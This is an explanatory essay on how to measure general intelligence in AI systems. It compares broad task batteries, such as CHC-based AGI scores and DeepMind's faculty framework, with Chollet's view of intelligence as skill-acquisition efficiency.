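# Measuring general intelligence in AI: broad test batteries or the ability to learn

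## The question and its terms: skill, ability and learning

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence is the capacity of a system to do well across many kinds of task, as an ordinary adult can and a chess program cannot. People disagree about how far present AI systems have it, partly because they disagree about how to measure it. Some researchers measure it with a task battery, a set of varied tests whose results they combine into a single score or profile. Others reply that such a score shows what the system's training prepared it for, and that a test of general intelligence should measure how well the system learns things it was not prepared for. The choice matters because the two methods can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

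### Two systems and one test

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, ten on each of ten topics. System A answers 90 correctly. After practising on examples that include the right answers, it scores 90 again on new questions of the same kind, however much practice it gets. System B answers 40 correctly at first, but 90 of the new questions after ten practice examples per topic.

Which system looks more intelligent depends on what is measured. Before practice, A scores 90 and B scores 40, so A ranks first. After practice, they tie. If they are ranked by improvement, B comes first because it gains 50 points and A gains none. All three results are correct, and each is useful to somebody. A hospital that needs answers on exactly those ten topics tomorrow should take A. A firm whose topics change every month should probably take B, provided that somebody can supply the ten examples, because A will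 stay at its starting score on each new topic.

A had only ten questions left to gain, so a flat score at 90 is weak evidence that a system cannot learn. The example stipulates that A cannot, but a real tester would have to find topics on which A starts badly. B's score could also have risen without B learning anything new about the topic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) and found that 21.1% require a particular output format, which can be a difficulty in itself. If the practice examples mainly showed B how to lay out its answers, then B already had the knowledge and the first test failed to measure it.

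Speed of learning is not a single number either. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) imagines one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, and another who starts slowly but is faster than the first beyond 90%. Which student appears to be the better learner depends on where the tester stops. If B's testers had stopped at two examples per topic, they might have dismissed B.

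Psychologists who test children met a version of this problem long ago. Most reasoning tests are static, meaning that the child works through a fixed series of items without feedback. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* describes the result as a snapshot of the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. Dynamic testing adds teaching to the test. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* describes a format in which the child takes a pre-test, receives training and then takes a post-test. The idea goes back to Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished what a child can do alone from what they can do with help from someone more capable. A static test of systems A and B would give only their scores of 90 and 40, while a dynamic test would also show that B can reach 90.

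### Skill, ability and construct validity

Skill is how well a system performs a particular task at a given time. The scores of 90 and 40 measure skill directly. An ability is a trait that helps a system perform many tasks, including new ones, and a tester infers it from performance. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. It adds that an ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving a car.

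He illustrates the difference with the competitions that AI researchers hold for planning programs. These programs plan very well, but they cannot tell, across a range of problems, which ones call for planning. The researchers decide that and build the planning module into each application. So the programs are skilled at planning problems, but the people who built them are the ones who can draw on planning as a resource when they meet something new.

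Nobody can observe an ability directly. Psychologists call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that construct validation is involved whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition. Intelligence is such a quality, and Bean and colleagues use it as their example. They write that if a benchmark of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or even misleading.

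AI benchmarks do poorly by this standard. Of the articles in the Bean review, 78.2% define what their benchmark is supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Only 53.4% of the articles present any evidence of construct validity. A test can also turn out to measure something other than what it was designed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. One of them, BBQ, is meant to test social bias, but its ranking of models by accuracy is closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so it may well be measuring reasoning instead.

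A's score of 90 is therefore good evidence of skill at these ten topics. Whether it is also evidence of general ability depends on how A achieved it. Chen describes two AI agents, the first trained on material related to an intelligence test and the second not. The first may score higher on that test even if the second is better at other tasks. Today's training sets are so large that outsiders can hardly check them for overlap with a test.

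### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The contrast between the two systems resembles an older distinction in psychology. Following Raymond Cattell, psychologists divide human intelligence into crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has gained through experience and schooling, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems when earlier knowledge is not enough. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Cattell held that fluid intelligence rises until young adulthood, levels off and then declines, while crystallized intelligence can keep growing well into adulthood and falls only slowly towards the end of life.

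People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor that accounts for these correlations the g factor. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a leading account of human cognitive abilities, g is at the top, and the broad abilities below it include fluid and crystallized intelligence.

Cattell also proposed that people build crystallized ability by investing fluid ability. *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* summarizes the idea as fluid ability helping a child acquire the knowledge that later counts as crystallized. A person's score on a knowledge test can therefore also indicate their fluid ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, and their skill is evidence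 of that capacity. A chess program may instead play well by following rules that its programmers wrote, in which case its skill is not evidence of a general capacity to learn.

Describing A as all crystallized intelligence and B as mostly fluid is only loosely accurate, although Chollet draws roughly this parallel, with crystallized skill on one side and the ability to acquire skills on the other. Solving a novel problem at the first attempt is a different achievement from improving over ten worked examples, and a system could do either without the other. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* notes that most tests of human reasoning are static, so someone who gave B such a test would still see only its score before practice.

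### Three things called learning

People who say that intelligence is the ability to learn may have any of three processes in mind when they talk about AI.

Pretraining is a model's initial, large-scale training on data. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output. Developers usually train the model further before releasing it, which also changes the weights.

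In-context learning is improvement from examples or feedback in the model's current input. For example, a user can put a few sorted complaint letters into a language model's prompt, and the model will often sort the next one correctly. The model's weights don't change, so nothing remains once the examples leave the input, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens to a loss of long-term memory. The same survey notes that the method works when the model already has enough knowledge to generalize from a few examples, so a quick gain in context partly reflects pretraining. Examples of different tasks in one prompt can interfere with one another, according to *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), so B's practice on ten topics might go better one topic at a time.

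Continual learning is lasting learning that happens after a model's release and accumulates across tasks and sessions. Current language models mostly lack it. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe them as largely static once deployed and compare them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Researchers can keep changing a model's weights after release, but new training may damage what earlier training achieved. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies the simplest case by training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and checking how well each model can still use the earlier facts after training on the later ones.

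If system B's practice examples sit in the prompt, B scores 90 while they stay there and 40 once they are gone. If the examples change its weights, B may keep scoring 90 unless later training erodes the skill. An employer would care a great deal about this difference, but the test result is the same in both cases. System A also learned. If its 90 came from pretraining, someone who counts pretraining as learning can call A a capable learner whose learning has stopped. Someone who counts only lasting change after release will deny that A is a learner, and will want to test B again a week later before deciding whether B is one.

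Much of the dispute over "the ability to learn" depends on which of these processes the speaker means, and the lines between them can also be disputed. Behrouz and colleagues treat pretraining as a form of in-context learning in which the context is all the training data. That may be right mathematically, but for a tester the processes still differ in when the learning happens, how much data it takes and whether it lasts.

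### Two old conceptions of machine intelligence

The disagreement is about as old as the field. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, defined it as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By this definition, a test should measure performance, and A is ahead of B until B has had its practice. Hernández-Orallo thinks the definition explains both why AI succeeded and why machines came to perform such tasks without being intelligent. Researchers put so much knowledge of the task into a system that a test of the system is partly a test of the researchers. He suggests that the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, rather than the machine itself, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov.

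The other conception puts learning at the centre. John McCarthy, another founder, called AI the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, which leaves open what intelligence is. Hernández-Orallo specifies the aim as machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet quotes this as a paraphrase of McCarthy, but Hernández-Orallo presents it as going beyond McCarthy. The difference matters a little because, on Chollet's account, McCarthy sought generality through better stores of knowledge.

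Turing (1950) contains an early form of the idea of comparing machines by how well they respond to teaching. Alan Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. The first attempt would probably fail, so the experimenter would have to teach one such machine "and see how well it learns", then try another and see whether it did better or worse. Turing reported that he had tried this with one simple child machine, but that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The same paper also describes his imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human being in conversation. The game tests how well the machine performs at the time, regardless of how it was taught.

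Neither conception fully settles the invented case. B improved with practice, but the phrase "have not been prepared for" applies to B as much as to A. If B's training had covered all ten topics and the examples only prompted it to use what it had already learned, then B had been prepared too.

### Definition and measurement

So far this section has not separated the question of what intelligence is from the question of what evidence would show that a system has it. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from the social sciences that keeps such questions apart. It starts from a background concept, which is the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition, and then build instruments, such as tests and scoring rules, to produce measurements. Debates about whether the definition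 captures what people care about are conceptual, while debates about whether the instrument captures the definition are operational. Evidence that bears on one kind of debate may not help settle the other.

The psychologist Edwin Boring deliberately defined measurable intelligence as what the tests of intelligence test, at least until further observation allowed a better definition. His definition is clear, but it rules out asking whether a test measures intelligence badly, which is what critics of AI benchmarks want to ask.

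What intelligence is and how to measure it are separate questions, so a person can say that intelligence is the ability to learn and still measure it with a test battery. Human intelligence testing does something close to this. People are given many short tasks, and testers infer broad abilities from the pattern of scores, assuming that nobody has practised for them. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how much skill at new tasks a system gains for the knowledge and experience it has had, but he also recommends batteries, provided that neither the system nor its developers know the tasks in advance. Conversely, someone who thinks intelligence consists of competence at a great many tasks cannot test all of them, and might reasonably take fast learning on a sample as a sign of how many others the system could learn.

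Two people may therefore agree that intelligence is the ability to learn and still disagree about what system A's score of 90 shows. If AI systems with high scores are usually also good learners, as people with high scores are, the score is evidence of learning ability and A is an exception. If developers can produce high scores by preparation alone, the score is hardly evidence of learning ability. A definition of intelligence can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI systems get their scores.

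## The case for a broad battery of tasks

Supporters of task batteries point out that a tester can observe only performance, even when testing for learning. Testers could see System B's capacity to learn when its score rose from 40 to 90 after practice. If learning is part of intelligence, the tester can add tasks that require it and report the result beside the others. Psychologists don't treat learning as separate from other cognitive tasks either. Hernández-Orallo quotes the view that g "is common to all cognitive tasks including learning tasks".

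A broad battery also makes it easy to spot systems that do only one thing well. A chess program can beat every human player and still score close to zero on a battery that includes reading a story and describing a photograph. A test with one kind of task can't identify these systems, because developers may have built a system only for that kind of task. Separate scores for each kind of task also show where a system is weak, which helps people fix the weakness or work around it.

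Choosing the tasks is hard, because nobody can test them all and a tester with a free choice may pick the ones that a favoured system does well. Some supporters therefore use a list that psychologists drew up to describe people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It counts the borrowed list as a strength, since a system cannot pass by excelling at a convenient subset. But it cautions that this kind of breadth means covering many domains, which doesn't show that a system can transfer its skills to new conditions.

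### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The borrowed list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built by applying factor analysis to human test scores. Suppose several hundred people take thirty short tests. Their scores on different tests will correlate, some more strongly than others. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with knowledge of facts than with the ability to rotate shapes in the mind. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying traits that would reproduce this pattern. It models a person's score on each test as a weighted sum of their levels on the traits, plus a part specific to the test. The weights show how much each test depends on each trait.

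The traits found this way also correlate with one another, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them, which gives CHC theory its three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and spatial scanning. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, visual processing and processing speed, and the top level is g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from a table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who combined John Carroll's three-level model with Cattell and John Horn's theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence.

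*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It reports that almost all major clinical intelligence tests given to one person at a time have moved towards CHC-based designs since the late 1990s. It also refers readers to psychologists who criticise the theory. CHC is further limited by its reliance on factor analysis, which works on differences between people and so cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, however important that ability is.

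### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, who include McGrew, define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of ability. Because the standard is one person, a system need not have the combined knowledge of all experts. But a score of 100% describes somebody who has mastered every area in the battery, which demands much more than a college degree.

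The battery has ten components, each worth 10 of the 100 points. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. They scored two language models made by OpenAI.

| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
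| Reading and writing | Recognizing letters, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems without relying only on learned routines | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0 | 0 |
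| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate access to stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years. Twelve of those points come from tasks with images, video or sound, on which GPT-4 scored 0. Reasoning rose the most of any single component, from 0 to 7. Three components did not change. One is memory retrieval, where both models produce ideas and words fluently but get 0 of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements. One question in that part asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there.

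Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues instead specify tasks, illustrate each with examples, and leave the grader to test the system with the best materials available at the time. They usually treat success on a named dataset as necessary for a task but not sufficient. This avoids some of the problems with fixed datasets, which can cover their subject badly or turn up in a model's training data. A grader who suspects that a model has trained on the questions can rephrase them or write new ones. However, the score then depends partly on the grader's judgement. The tasks vary in precision, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates. Another careful grader might well give GPT-5 a score other than 57%.

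Few people seem to have scored newer models on the battery. In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the 2025 model that scored 57%, and there appear to be no published scores for 2026 models. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year is nearly over, and published scores don't show how far the newest systems have come.

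### Why long-term memory storage scored zero

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 on long-term memory storage, the component that concerns learning most directly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the capability to continually learn new information, and to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store" it from recent experience. The tasks are ordinary ones, such as recalling the name of somebody the system met yesterday, summarizing the end of a draft novel it read the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Four points are for linking previously unrelated things, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall.

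Either model can summarize a story that is still in its input, but that counts as reading or working memory in this battery. This component measures what a model retains after a delay, and a model whose weights do not change after release cannot store yesterday's conversation internally.

Developers and users work around the gap with what the paper calls "capability contortions". One is to keep everything in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. A programmer may paste in an entire codebase at the start of each session, so that the model appears to know the project. In the battery's terms, the model is using working memory in place of long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real remedy might be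 a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in.

Another workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. This reduces hallucinations, but they argue that it hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall the knowledge in its weights, and it has no memory of its own experience that it can update. Neither weakness is visible in the finished answer. Scoring each ability separately helps reveal them, provided that the grader stops the system from using one ability in place of another.

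Supporters can fairly say that their battery revealed the deficit that critics of batteries complain about. The deficit extends slightly beyond memory storage, since GPT-5 also scored 0 on the one point that the reasoning component gives for adaptation. Graders can test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to infer it from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 therefore earned none of the 11 points that most plainly require learning during or after the test. It did get 2 of the 4 points for induction, which also involves finding a rule, but from examples rather than feedback.

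Eleven points is also rather little, since a system could lose all of them and still score 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem. They describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it, and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits awkwardly with a score that adds the parts up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions this use of an ordinary average, and changing the weights would also change the total.

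The component is also narrower than the word "learning" suggests. Most of its tasks test whether the system retained information. A few test whether it can carry out a procedure or follow a preference it was taught earlier. None measures how many examples the system needed to become good at an unfamiliar kind of work, which is how A and B differed. A battery could include such a task, but this one leaves almost no room for it.

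### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives learning a larger role. Its first framework, *Levels of AGI* (Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, 2023), rates systems by how capable and how general they are, with levels set by percentiles of performance. The framework classifies systems that have already been measured, but does not specify which human capabilities to measure or how.

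Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

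Learning here means acquiring new knowledge, skills or behaviour through experience, study or instruction. It has six kinds:

- forming concepts
- associating things that occur together
- learning from reward and punishment
- learning by watching others
- learning a skill through practice
- learning a language, including programming languages

Memory is a separate faculty that keeps what the system has learned. Burnell and colleagues admit that learning and memory are hard to test separately, but they describe failures specific to each. A system that recalls old facts perfectly but cannot take in a correction has failed at learning. If it takes in the correction but loses it by the following week, its memory has failed. The Hendrycks battery would record both failures under long-term memory storage.

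The proposed test has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in several formats and at several levels of difficulty. They keep the tasks private, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might beat 95% of the sample at reasoning and 20% at learning, and its profile would show the two numbers separately.

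This design is stricter than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It replaces "a well-educated adult" with an actual group of people whose scores anyone can look up, and a total score cannot hide a weakness in one faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues exclude it from their ten faculties because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection, although they want testers to report it.

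The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a way of hiding a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues think it best to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this makes some tests hard to interpret. If a system can look up historical events during a memory test, the testers learn only how well it searches.

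The DeepMind design is so far mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems, and the authors report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post with nearly the same title as the paper, announced a public competition on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests. A battery can in principle include tests of learning, but in March 2026 the people best placed to build such a battery did not yet have adequate tests of learning.

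### The claim that breadth is already enough

Some people think that AI's broad performance already shows it has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science at the University of California San Diego. According to the university's account of the essay, by Erika Johnson, they understand general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth within them.

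Their argument depends on holding machines to the standard we use for people. No person is free of error or competent at everything, so general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every task. It doesn't require a body either, they argue, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Language models hallucinate, but people have false memories and biases, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence.

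They then assess evidence in tiers, much as we do when judging whether a stranger is intelligent. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They think that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. As evidence for the first tier, Johnson mentions a 2025 Turing test study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans to be human.

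Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 57% of the way to AGI, while Chen and colleagues hold that models of its kind are already there. They disagree mostly about the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues require a high level on all ten components. Chen and colleagues require roughly what we would accept as sufficient in an individual person, and they think industry leaders ask too much when they demand instant learning. One could extend their reasoning to memory storage, since most of us would still call a doctor intelligent after she developed anterograde amnesia. But this comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because the doctor acquired her knowledge as people do, and the dispute is over whether a model's knowledge is the same kind of evidence of intelligence.

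In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term always meant flexible competence in novel situations, never success on a fixed set of tests. The term's history partly supports them. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book that made "artificial general intelligence" its title described systems able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also cite Hendrycks and colleagues as reaffirming the need for dependable generalization. That is a generous reading of a definition that mentions only versatility and proficiency, although Marcus signed both papers and can speak to what he meant.

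Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, experimenters trained pigeons to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds then sorted pictures they had never seen. This does not show that pigeons have an abstract idea of a person. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident.

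Supporters of batteries can reply that the news experiment is an argument for a richer battery, since the difference between models and people showed up in behaviour once the researchers looked at confidence as well as the verdict. The pigeons are a harder case, because they passed a test on new pictures, which is the kind of test people usually recommend to guard against rote learning. Still, a few more tasks, such as sorting drawings or picking out people by what they are doing, would probably have revealed the limits of what the birds had learned.

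Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, objects to the comparison itself. He argues that we have no rival explanation when people behave intelligently, but that we do have one for a language model, because engineers built it to predict tokens (the chunks of text it works with) by statistical optimization. He thinks this explains the output without any appeal to intelligence. But if neuroscientists one day fully worked out the mechanism of human thought, the same reasoning would oblige us to stop calling people intelligent. It is also doubtful that the known mechanism explains much. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

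Salvaggio (2026) says in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the *Nature* claim rests on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. That seems right about Chen and colleagues, but using a test battery doesn't require accepting functionalism. Burnell and colleagues say their framework concerns what a system can accomplish and not how, and a person can accept such a measurement without taking a view on whether the system thinks.

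### Human tests and machine test-takers

Even if we set aside whether machines think, an equal score on a human test may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, because the test's makers could assume a human test-taker. Psychologists trust a ten-minute test of working memory because they know, from studying large numbers of people, what else tends to go with a high score, but nobody has established those connections for language models.

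In the Hendrycks scores, for example, GPT-4 received full marks for writing, 3 out of 3, but 0 out of 1 for simple letter tasks, such as naming the missing letter in "do_r". Almost anyone who writes good prose could name that letter, because people learn letters before they learn to write essays. GPT-4 takes in text as tokens, often several letters long, and can write an essay without much grasp of spelling. An examiner who inferred from the essay that it could do the letter tasks would be wrong. Working memory is another doubtful case. To reverse a list of numbers they have heard, a person must hold it in mind, whereas the model has the list in its input the whole time.

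*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will continue to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single domain, and will make errors that few humans would make. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the mistake of ignoring such differences the ascription fallacy. An observer commits it by seeing a machine produce the same output as a person and crediting the machine with the competence that explains the person's output. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices well after training on more than ten million decisions from psychological experiments. On one standard decision task, they found that other language models with no special training came close to Centaur's fit when given a description of the task's structure. Centaur's good match to human behaviour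 on that task was therefore weak evidence that it works as people do.

Supporters can reply that a battery for AGI doesn't need the machine to work as people do. Centaur's makers wanted to model human cognition, so the mechanism mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system can do the things a well-educated adult can do. If GPT-5 can solve the algebra problems, including rephrased and newly written ones, it can do algebra, whatever goes on inside it. GPT-4's 0 for letters and 3 for writing are both correct, and the odd combination showed up because the battery tested the two separately. Burnell and colleagues expect such differences. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines, and they want each faculty tested in several formats so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result.

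The reply works for the tasks in the battery and close variations on them. It is weaker for other tasks, and people want a measure of general intelligence mainly to learn about those. A few narrow tasks can stand for a broad ability in humans because research has shown that people's narrow abilities rise and fall together. GPT-4's abilities with letters and essays did not. Until somebody shows which abilities go together in AI systems, "reasoning" or "working memory" on a machine's profile only labels the tasks it did, and a tester who wants to know about other tasks has to test those too.

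## The case for learning efficiency

People who want to measure learning instead of competence usually cite Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which he published in November 2019 while working at Google. He starts from the problem that the same score on a human test can mean one thing for a person and another for a machine. He wanted a definition of intelligence that researchers could turn into tests for comparing AI systems with one another and with people. He defined it as skill-acquisition efficiency, and he spends a good part of the essay explaining why skill itself is an inadequate measure.

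### How developers buy skill

A developer can raise a system's score on a task without making the system any better at learning, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program (priors) or by training it on a great many examples (experience). Chollet argues that with unlimited priors or unlimited training data, developers can produce any level of skill at a task. The system may still be no better at anything else.

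Chollet uses chess as an example of skill that comes mostly from priors. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell hoped that work on chess programs would lead towards a full account of human thinking. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, according to Chollet, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but very little about cognition. He adds that what they had built was no use beyond similar board games.

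A lookup table is the extreme case of skill that comes from data. Suppose somebody records the right move for so many situations in a video game that every situation a player could meet is close to a recorded one. A program that finds the nearest entry and copies its move will play very well. But if the designers change the rules, the table is useless until somebody fills it in again.

People can't acquire skill in either of these ways, so Chollet treats a person's skill at chess as evidence of a general capacity to learn, but not a machine's. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that benchmarks show that a model has reached a certain level of behaviour, but not how it got there. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

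Chollet thinks testing more tasks doesn't solve the problem when developers know what the tasks are, as they do with the collections of Atari games and language problems that researchers had built by 2019. A developer who can prepare a system for one game can prepare it for fifty, one after another. Preparing for the longer list takes more work, but the test still measures skill at known tasks.

The effort of preparation matters more than this argument suggests, though. If preparing separately for ten thousand tasks takes more effort than building a system that learns, then a high score on all ten thousand is some evidence of learning. That evidence weakens as preparation gets easier, and preparation may now be very easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a loop in which a model writes new tasks of a given kind, solves them, checks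 the solutions with a reliable program and then trains on its own successful reasoning. The loop can produce millions of tasks, and a test-taker that has practised on that many may hardly need to adapt to the next one.

According to the same paper, today's reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and its answers can be checked exactly. Companies have met both conditions for programming at considerable expense, and they would have to spend again to meet them in other fields.

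Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence and draw a conclusion from it that supports both sides of the debate. They argue that skill and intelligence can substitute for each other when all the conditions of a task are known. Intelligence is necessary only where conditions are unknown, or where nobody can supply a skill for every known condition. So a customer with a fixed list of jobs has no reason to care whether a system does them through intelligence or through skills its developer supplied. Pfister and Jud think that general AI could not rely on supplied skills alone, because everyday life keeps producing conditions that nobody foresaw and a skill includes no instructions for them.

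### Degrees of generalization

Generalization is success in situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet sorts it by how much the new situation differs.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples of that kind | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
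| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

He matches these degrees of generalization to the levels psychologists find in human abilities. Local generalization corresponds to skill at particular tasks, broad generalization to the broad abilities, and extreme generalization to the g factor. In 2019 he thought machine learning had dealt almost entirely with local generalization and that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalization.

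The boundaries between the degrees of generalization are not sharp, because whether a case is "of a familiar kind" depends on how broadly the tester defines the kind. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules, and makes the test harder by leaving some of the rules out of training. Its easier levels count as local generalization in Chollet's terms, and the paper describes its hardest level as a small step towards broad generalization. One could reasonably call all the levels local, since every world comes from one family of rules.

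The table also doesn't specify whom the situation has to be new to. A test photograph is new to a classifier that never trained on it, but the classifier's developers knew that it would have to sort cats from dogs, and they chose its design and training data accordingly. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Suppose an engineer learns that a driving test will include an icy bridge and writes a rule for icy bridges. The car then crosses the bridge safely, even though it has never been on an icy one. Under the developer-aware standard, this success doesn't count as generalization, because the engineer solved the problem in advance.

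This standard is hard for a tester to enforce, because it depends on what a group of engineers knew. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but developers who have seen public examples can guess what a secret test will contain. *ARC-AGI-3* says that test designers will now have to make their private tasks differ in kind from any examples they publish.

### The definition in words

Chollet's definition covers a system that learns a task in two phases. During training, the system responds to situations from the task, receives feedback, and uses this experience to produce what Chollet calls a skill program, a procedure for doing the task. During evaluation, the program faces new situations and can no longer change. Skill is the program's score in this second phase. Chollet therefore treats skill as a property of the program and intelligence as a property of the system that produced it.

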